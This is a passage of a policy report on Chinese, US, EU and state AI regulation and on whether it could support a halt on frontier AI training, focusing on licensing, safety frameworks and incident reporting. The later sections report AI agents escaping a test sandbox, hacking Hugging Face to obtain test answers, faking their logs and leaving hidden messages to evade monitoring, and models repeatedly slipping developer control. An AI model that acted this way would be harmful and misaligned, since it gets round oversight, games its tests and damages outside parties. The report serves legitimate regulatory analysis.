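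The pass marks would also be unsuitable for such dangers. A model may give a risky answer to 100 of 1,000 questions and still pass. That may be tolerable for offensive remarks, since each one does limited harm. But a model that tries to escape in one session out of a thousand would score 99.9%, although a single successful escape could be a disaster.

The earlier TC260 document came a little closer. It told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test for any of this. The 2025 requirements omit that passage. They do require companies to check models for backdoors and to separate the training environment from the one that serves users, which might help a little to contain a model.

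### Research, internal models and compute

The most serious gap for a halt is in Article 2 of the Interim Measures, which exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI but do not offer it to the public in mainland China.

A Shanghai company that puts a chatbot in an app, using a model trained with 2 × 10^22 FLOP, has to file. Another company there that trains a model with 10^27 FLOP, 50,000 times as much, does not have to file if only its own engineers use it, to design the next model. The MIRI draft would require the first company to get approval before training and would make the second company's training run illegal.

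If the second company later launches its model as a chatbot, the CAC will test it, but by then the model may have finished its work on the successor. The company could also stay outside the measures by selling access only to customers abroad. It is less clear whether the measures apply to publishing the weights for download. They cover services, including those offered through a programming interface, but do not mention weights, so a developer could argue that a downloadable file is not a service.

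Whether a company has to file does not depend on compute. The CAC's latest notice includes three services that run on phones, so their models have to be small. Neither the measures nor the two standards set a FLOP threshold or require a company to report the size of a training run. TC260's 2024 document mentions chips, but mainly so that companies check the security of their supply, and Article 6 of the measures encourages companies to share computing resources. This is industrial policy, and its aim is the opposite of a compute cap's.

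Even so, the procedure does affect development. A company that plans to sell in China must not train on a source if regulators would consider more than 5% of its content illegal or unhealthy, so it has to think about the filing before training starts. A government could use the same pressure against dangerous capabilities. China already has local offices that take applications, a national office that completes them and inspectors who can demand technical explanations. Turning the filing into a training licence would require large changes to the law but fairly modest ones to the bureaucracy. China would have to extend the filing duty to unreleased models, replace most of the question bank and make the decision before training.

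### Chinese legislation in 2025 and 2026

China has added to its AI rules since 2023, mostly by covering more kinds of service. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey for the law firm Han Kun, traces the rules from algorithms in 2022 through synthetic media in 2023 to measures on human-like companions in 2026. The synthetic media rules reach further up the supply chain than most because they require companies that supply the technology to file, as well as those that offer the service.

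China's amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, includes the law's first article on AI. It commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives regulators a firmer basis for later rules but does not itself require anyone to get permission.

Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, includes loss of human control among the dangers of AI. The framework is official guidance, though, and sets no test that a company must pass before launch.

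Two statements in November 2026 suggest that the law could follow. China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, and *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the danger of losing control of AI. The agency's promise matters more here, because a system's life cycle would normally include its training. The new standards would fill the gap left by Article 2, but only if they cover training and companies have to meet them. China has not enacted them yet. The *Qiushi* essay has no legal force, although it makes the subject safer for officials to raise.

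### Political control of the regulator

Some people expect China to find it easier than a democracy would to impose a training licence. Its leadership does not need to win over an opposition party or wait for a court, and companies rarely fight regulators in public. In 2020 the authorities stopped the payments company Ant Group's stock market launch at the last minute, after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulation. A government that can do this to one of its most valuable companies can presumably stop a training run.

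The Ant case also supports the opposing view. The authorities acted when the political mood changed, and a company with better connections might have been treated differently. Chinese regulators often enforce rules in campaigns, with bursts of activity followed by neglect. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the 2025 test standard, finds it unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese AI companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

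Local officials have their own reasons to be lenient. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) presented the city's more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total, as an economic achievement. The city's internet office receives the applications from Beijing companies. The national CAC makes the final decision on filings, which limits the effect of local leniency, but a halt would also need local officials to report large clusters and secret training runs. China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution is a discouraging precedent. Officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry, until the central government sent its own inspectors.

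Central inspection did improve matters in that case, and Chinese nuclear regulators, who also answer to the party, work with international inspectors at civil nuclear sites. A lack of independence therefore does not rule out competent enforcement. The harder problem is that no Chinese regulator could refuse the leadership if it wanted a more powerful model. This is a good reason for a halt agreement to rely on foreign inspectors, as MIRI's draft does, and to give less weight to how strict the domestic licence looks.

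### Pre-release testing in the United States

No Western government appears to have a statute requiring developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. The EU requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, but the developers run the tests themselves and do not wait for the Commission to approve the results. The US federal government has come closer than the EU to requiring a licence, without a new law.

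Until 2026, the US arrangements were clearly voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. Other leading companies joined later. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does the testing.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order has three main elements on frontier models:

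- The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities.
- Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
- Developers and the government may choose together which partners get early access.

This part of the order explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of the same model. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, including Americans.

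Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events together amount to a licensing system. The think tank, which is critical of Trump, says OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

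That argument convincingly explains the pressure on OpenAI, but the legal position is more mixed. The export controls were binding and do work through licences, because a company needs the Commerce Department's permission to supply a controlled item to foreigners. The disclaimer in the June order did not prevent this, since it covers only the order's section on frontier models. The request to OpenAI had no comparable legal basis in the order, so OpenAI could have refused it and risked the consequences.

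A general duty to get approval would have a weaker legal basis. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that courts would quickly block a permit system if the administration imposed it without authority from an existing or new statute. If judges treat a model's software or output as protected speech, even a licensing law passed by Congress would probably need clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court, a test that China's filing rules do not face.

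The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but kept it secret, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covers, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two assessments are not independent. Still, a developer cannot be sure it satisfies rules it may not be allowed to read, and researchers cannot judge whether the tests cover anything beyond hacking.

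Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June action arbitrary because it followed no published threshold and came after customers had started to use the model. The James Madison Institute worries that a later administration could use even a well-designed licensing system as a political tool. Both objections also apply to a halt, because an agency with secret criteria could spare a favoured company's training run and stop a rival's.

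More recently, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports this deadline and three proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described an earlier Senate draft that would grant a similar power but also override state AI laws. The three newer proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

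The MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing system, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. It would let an American official refuse a release, a power that the June order disclaims. But like China's filing, it would not restrict training or internal use.

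## Safety duties whose limits the developer sets

An official who can refuse a licence needs a standard for judging applications. China's filing process has one, but it mostly covers the content of a chatbot's answers. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have rules about more serious dangers, such as models that escape human control or help build weapons, but these rules let the developer make the initial decision about how much risk is acceptable.

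### Article 55 and the EU's Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act gives providers of systemic-risk models four extra duties, which Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists as model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, serious-incident handling, and cybersecurity. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Providers must assess and mitigate risks that stem from developing a model as well as from selling or using it, according to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*.

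artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* includes the Act's broad definition of systemic risk. The definition covers risks specific to highly capable general-purpose models that can spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, for example by harming public health, security or fundamental rights. But the Act sets no maximum probability for such harm, so a provider that has to "mitigate" a risk might reduce it slightly or almost eliminate it.

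The details are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter names four risks that every signatory has to examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory deals with them as follows:

1. It writes a safety framework, which has to be in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model.
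2. For each of the four risks, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.
3. It describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when its models will get there.
4. It evaluates the model and compares the results with the tiers, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests.
5. It decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it has to reduce them before it continues to develop, sell or use the model.
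6. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would make that explanation fail.

The fifth step comes close to what a halt requires because it can stop development as well as release, but the company makes the decision. One signatory might refuse to release a model that could guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous virus, while another might refuse only if the model could guide a complete novice. Both could follow the code's procedure if they justified their tiers.

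The AI Office can disagree with the tiers a company sets. It receives the full framework, and any update, within five business days of the company confirming it. Signing the code is only a way of showing compliance with Article 55, so the Office could conclude that a company with lax tiers is failing to mitigate systemic risk even if its paperwork is complete. The Office does not appear to have published any decision rejecting a company's tiers, but its enforcement powers are only four months old, so the lack of a rejection is weak evidence of how strict it will be.

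The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had roughly two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no large Chinese developer. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign and argued that the code went beyond the Act.

Companies that don't sign the code still have all the duties of Article 55. Under Article 55(2), they must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" unless they follow a European harmonised standard. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the code and explain the gaps, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. By not signing, Meta gained some freedom over its methods, but it has to persuade the Commission that they are adequate.

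### The framework laws in three US states

Three US states require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, was the first and took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of its wording. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters:

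- using national standards, international standards and industry best practice;
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
- applying safeguards on the basis of those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
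- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure that its own staff carry all this out;
- managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

The states do define which harms count. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

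This definition sets the size of the disaster but not the highest acceptable chance of it. A developer could accept a 1% annual chance of such an incident, or a 0.001% chance, and comply with the law either way. The developer also doesn't have to express its threshold as a probability. None of the three laws mentions automated AI research, although a framework would probably have to address such research where it creates a risk from internal use.

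A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

Frontier developers of any size also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their framework. A statement does not break the rule if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

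The main differences between the three laws are in this table:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Level of description | How the developer "approaches" each matter | "In detail" how it "handles" each matter | How the developer "approaches" each matter |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
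| Highest penalty for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Highest penalty for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only large frontier developers are liable for them. A developer is liable if it fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

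Because the penalty depends on what a company has promised, a specific promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. The attorney general can clearly test a promise such as "we will stop training if the model can copy itself to another server", but it is hard to see what would breach "we will consider further safeguards as capabilities increase". New York makes vagueness harder by requiring companies to describe matters "in detail". According to the New York State Senate's text of the act, the state's new AI office may also consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks. The office might be able to use its rulemaking power to demand more precise thresholds, but the act does not mention any power to set the thresholds itself.

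*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of an emerging consensus on implementing and publishing safety frameworks, and mentions similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. But the agreement is about the form of the rules, so a dozen states could pass the same law without any of them deciding what a safe model is.

### Independent audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days before the duty applies. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the act as the only US AI law that requires third-party audits. From January 2027, Illinois also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement like New York's, but they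 must renew it every year.

The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make any payment depend on the results. The developer must let the auditor see all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

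The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses the quality of the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get a redacted copy, so the auditor may know much more than the officials who enforce the law.

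Auditors can catch things that outsiders would miss. If a framework promises a human review before each major training run, an auditor can ask for the records of every review and compare them with the company's computing logs. However, the Illinois audit checks compliance, and the law does not require an opinion on whether the framework's thresholds are safe. If a company followed a reckless framework, the auditor would have to report that it complied. The auditor could presumably add a warning, but the company could continue as before.

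### California's verification bodies and auditor register

California passed two laws on auditing in September 2026, but neither requires any developer to be audited. SB 813 creates a category of officially recognised auditors called independent verification organisations. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the scheme voluntary. The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not make an audit a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system.

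The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and the criteria for recognising these bodies. It must consider their expertise and independence, and applicants must submit the tests and methods they plan to use. The agency must also set up working groups on standards that include both engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts.

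A developer might still choose an audit because a good result could help it argue in court that it acted responsibly. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This incentive is weaker for the disasters that halt plans are meant to prevent, since a company may not expect to face an ordinary lawsuit after one.

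AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or carry out a covered AI audit without registering. Auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register.

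Together the two laws help create the auditing profession that a licensing authority would need. If California later required an audit before training, it would already have recognised auditors and rules on conflicts of interest. Other governments are considering similar schemes. DLA Piper mentions a draft federal bill under which the US government would license verification bodies for large developers to hire, and a Virginia law ordering a study of the idea.

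### A developer that raises its own limit

Suppose a large frontier developer has offices in all three states, sells its models in the EU and has signed the Code of Practice. In January 2028 it publishes a framework that lets AI agents carry out AI research. Once agents lead more than 50% of its research projects, a threshold the company chose itself, a human must approve each experiment before it runs.

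In May, agents are doing 55% of the company's research, and the company introduces the approvals its framework promised. This kind of research could lead to superintelligence, but none of the three attorneys general has grounds to sue, and they would still have none if the company had set its threshold at 90%.

By summer the approvals are slowing the company down. On 1 September, when agents are leading 60% of projects, the company raises the threshold to 80% and ends the approvals. Under the state laws it has until 1 October to publish the new framework and a justification. The justification could be that rivals are automating faster, since the laws do not specify what counts as a good reason. This case is realistic, because the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

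The company's liability depends more on the order of events than on the danger. If the company had stopped the approvals on 20 August and changed its framework on 1 September, it would have broken its own rules for 12 days, and any of the three attorneys general could seek a penalty. After 1 September the same experiments would probably be lawful, although an attorney general could argue that the old framework still applied until the company published the new one.

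The size of the penalty is also uncertain, because the laws don't define what counts as one violation. If the company ran 200 unapproved experiments in those 12 days, a California court might treat them as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or as 200 violations, with a maximum of $200 million. In New York, where the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, the penalty for 200 violations could reach $598 million.

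As a signatory of the EU code, the company would have to send the AI Office its new framework by 8 September, with a note explaining what it changed and why. The 80% threshold satisfies the rule that at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. When agents reach 80%, the company could add a tier at 95%. The code requires companies to plan for more capable models but does not limit how high the tiers can go.

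| What the developer does | California and New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 50% and introduces approvals | No grounds to act | The auditor reports compliance | The AI Office may ask whether approvals are enough |
| Passes 50% without approvals | The attorney general may seek a penalty | The same, and the auditor should report the deviation | The AI Office may investigate a breach of Article 55 |
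| Raises the threshold to 80% | The state can insist on publication and a justification | The same, and the auditor checks that both happened | The AI Office may find the new limit inadequate |
| Hides bad test results when it justifies the change | The attorney general may seek a penalty for a misleading statement | The same, and the auditor may find the results | The AI Office may demand the results |

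The EU has the strongest position because Article 55 requires the company to mitigate risk regardless of its own framework. But the company can raise its threshold without the AI Office's approval, and it could run hundreds of experiments while officials studied the change. If it used the research agents only inside its US laboratories, the Act might not cover them. The state laws would cover them, but no state official can reject the new threshold.

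### The case for letting developers set limits

Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that his veto message called for regulation based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities develop, and that an expert group he convened then proposed the "trust but verify" approach behind SB 53.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They describe an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in methods that don't work, but waiting for certainty may leave people exposed to serious harm. They propose making companies produce evidence now and using it to write better rules later. Companies design the safeguards because they have much of the technical expertise, and public bodies check their claims.

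Letting developers set their own limits has considerable advantages. A legislator who wrote a fixed list of dangerous capabilities in 2023 would probably have left out some that matter today, and might have required tests that all current models pass or all fail. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies. If four developers would stop at a certain level of automated research and a fifth would not, a regulator has a reason to question the fifth, and a legislature has a draft standard that most of the industry has already accepted.

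The approach depends on verification, however, which is still the weaker part in California. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use third parties but does not require an independent audit. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step and think California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, better information about serious incidents and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. Several people involved in the report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law: one writer now works at Anthropic, another works at the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser works at OpenAI.

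### The missing level of acceptable risk

Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, objects that no rule sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. He also thinks companies' own risk reports consistently underestimate the threats. Better verification would help with the reports but would not supply the standard, because an auditor can confirm that a company stayed within its own limit even if no one outside the company has decided that the limit is safe.

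Aviation regulators do set such a limit, generally requiring that a catastrophic failure of a large aircraft's systems be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. The manufacturer does most of the engineering analysis, but it can't relax the limit to once in a million hours to compete with a cheaper aircraft.

Separate limits also leave nobody responsible for the total risk. Suppose five developers each accept a 1% annual chance of a catastrophe, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%, in the first year, and 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5%, over ten years. Each company might still consider its own 1% reasonable. A government that set a limit on the total risk to its population would have to divide that total among the companies, and none of the four laws does this.

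Developers' expertise does not settle who should make the final decision. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain made offshore operators write a safety case for each installation. Operators write it because they know their equipment best, but the regulator has to accept it before the installation may operate. An AI law could combine developers' expertise with an official veto in the same way, and ControlAI's proposal for mandatory safety cases is similar. California moved some way towards this in November 2026, when the governor's office recommended that the state set baseline standards instead of leaving this to the companies, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026).

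The harder objection to an outside standard is that regulators may not know what it should require. Aircraft engineers can calculate failure rates from tested parts and decades of flights. Nobody has comparable data on how often a new kind of model will deceive its developers, and a required probability of one in a billion would mean little if no test could measure it. Scher and colleagues conclude from this lack of data that large training runs should be illegal, while Ziosi and colleagues conclude that governments should first gather evidence. They disagree mostly about what might happen in the meantime. Gathering evidence makes sense if the early failures are small enough to learn from, but not if the first serious one could be irreversible.

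## Incident reporting as early warning

Governments can learn from early AI failures only if someone reports them. A report can serve as early warning for a halt only if it arrives before the harm the halt is meant to prevent and goes to someone who can act on it.

Accident reporting usually deals with harm that has already happened. After a factory explosion, a report helps people find the cause, compensate the victims and prevent another explosion. This works when each accident does limited damage. Supporters of a halt fear that the first accident involving superintelligence could leave nobody able to learn from it.

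Small accidents can warn of large ones. In US aviation, pilots, controllers and others send NASA around 100,000 confidential safety reports a year, many about mistakes and near misses that harmed nobody. The equivalent in AI would be a model escaping from a test environment without doing damage, or someone stealing a model's weights but not yet using them.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

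California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, point out that the three definitions are identical. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
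2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

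The first three categories of reportable incident require actual harm. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model and posted them online, the developer would have nothing to report under the first category until the theft injured or killed somebody. A model could copy itself to a rented server and run there for a month without falling under the third category, as long as it harmed nobody. Both events matter greatly for a halt because nobody can recall the copies once they spread. The second category covers disasters that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which officials would hear about even without a report.

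Only the fourth category can produce a warning before there are victims, and it covers only deception. Suppose a developer finds that its newest model can do six months of AI research in a week. A halt authority would want to know that the same day, but if the model behaves honestly, the discovery fits none of the four categories.

### Deadlines, contents and secrecy

Frontier developers of any size must report incidents, but only large ones face the laws' civil penalties. The table compares California's rules with New York's. The California rules are taken from the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site.

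| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the duty | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
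| First annual report by the state | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

New York's deadline is shorter, and its wording gives developers less room for delay. A company in California might argue that it hasn't "discovered" a critical safety incident until it has finished investigating. In New York, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the 72 hours.

Both periods are long given the speed of AI development. The cluster of 100,000 H100 chips used in the earlier examples performs about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in 15 days, enough to train a frontier model from scratch, and about 2.6 × 10^25 in 72 hours. Neither law requires the developer to stop using the model in the meantime.

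The report can be very brief. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the state offices only have to review reports from developers.

Incident reports are exempt from both states' public-records laws. The annual reports to the governor and legislature contain only anonymised, aggregated information. If a developer reported an incident in California in January 2026, the first published mention of it could come a year later, without the company's name. Because there are so few frontier developers, the state may also have to leave out most details to keep them anonymous.

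Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, even if no incident has occurred. In California, they do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the reporting page of the state's emergency office, Cal OES. In New York, the state office has to agree to a different schedule.

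These summaries could give better early warning than the incident reports, since a company might describe a dangerous ability months before it causes trouble. But the rule covers whatever assessments the company makes. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reporting depends on an assessment and the law sets no minimum for it, the company has a reason to do it badly or skip it. Skipping it might breach the company's own safety framework, which must cover internal use, but a superficial assessment would leave the summary with little useful information.

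California also makes the summaries hard to use. The attorney general and the emergency office may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but that provision doesn't cover the summaries, which only staff with a specific need to know may see. New York lets its office share both incident reports and summaries. If a California official read in a summary that a model had started to sabotage its developer's experiments, the official would have no express power to tell the federal government unless the sabotage also counted as a critical safety incident.

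### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. For the test it had switched off safeguards that normally block hacking and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. As far as anyone knows, nobody had told them to. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

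The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's later *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days afterwards, when Hugging Face told it. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later. OpenAI called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident", the news site Common Dreams reported.

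Of the three state laws, only California's was in force. Its first three categories of reportable incident clearly did not apply, because there were no known injuries and the damage was far below $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI was arguably not required to report under the fourth category either.

The first element is deception of the developer. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive. But they may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and in July there was no public evidence that they had tried to hide this. In late August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. This is stronger evidence of deception, because faking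 a log is a very clear way to subvert monitoring.

The second element excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* read this as expressly exempting the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them. The evaluation must be designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI's test measured hacking ability on set tasks, so the exclusion probably does not apply.

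The third element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that although autonomous hacking makes an AI system's actions more consequential, so do most improvements in capability, and that this incident was far removed from mass injury or damage. An attorney general could reply that the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and that the breach involved both. But the state would still have to show that the breach made an event with 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage materially more likely, which would be difficult because nobody has measured how likely such an event was before the breach.

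A company must report only if all three elements are present. Suppose its lawyer estimates a 70% chance that a court would find deception, a 90% chance that the evaluation exclusion would not apply, and a 30% chance that the court would find increased catastrophic risk. If these are independent, the chance that the company had to report is about 19%, and many companies would not report at those odds. Arnold and Llerena also see a circular problem, because a developer often can't tell whether an event was deceptive or dangerous without the kind of information the law is supposed to produce.

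### The official response in California

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, before METR published its findings about the faked logs, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the emergency office, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That describes the law fairly, but it doesn't explain why the state would not want to hear about this incident. In September, the California governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited revelations about AI agents working together to defeat companies' security protocols as part of the background to the state's recent action on AI.

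Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the breach in August. He subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026), and sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state relies on its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Both are general laws that could also apply to a polluter or a dishonest retailer.

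According to the complaint, OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state presents this as a recent admission, so the figure had presumably not been reported under SB 53. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. It also said the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

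OpenAI restricted the independent report's investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A regulator with the power to investigate would not have to accept such terms.

The state is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe up to $200,000. If it instead counted every customer whom OpenAI misled about its safeguards, the total could be much larger. Either way, the penalty would come long after the violations.

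### Later incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic found four in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

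If Anthropic is right, all four incidents fall outside the fourth category because the models didn't deceive their developer. If a model openly attacked a hospital's network, the company wouldn't have to report it until a patient was hurt. The law therefore doesn't cover a reckless model that hides nothing from its developer, although it may be just as dangerous as a deceptive one. The law also lets the company decide whether its own model deceived it.

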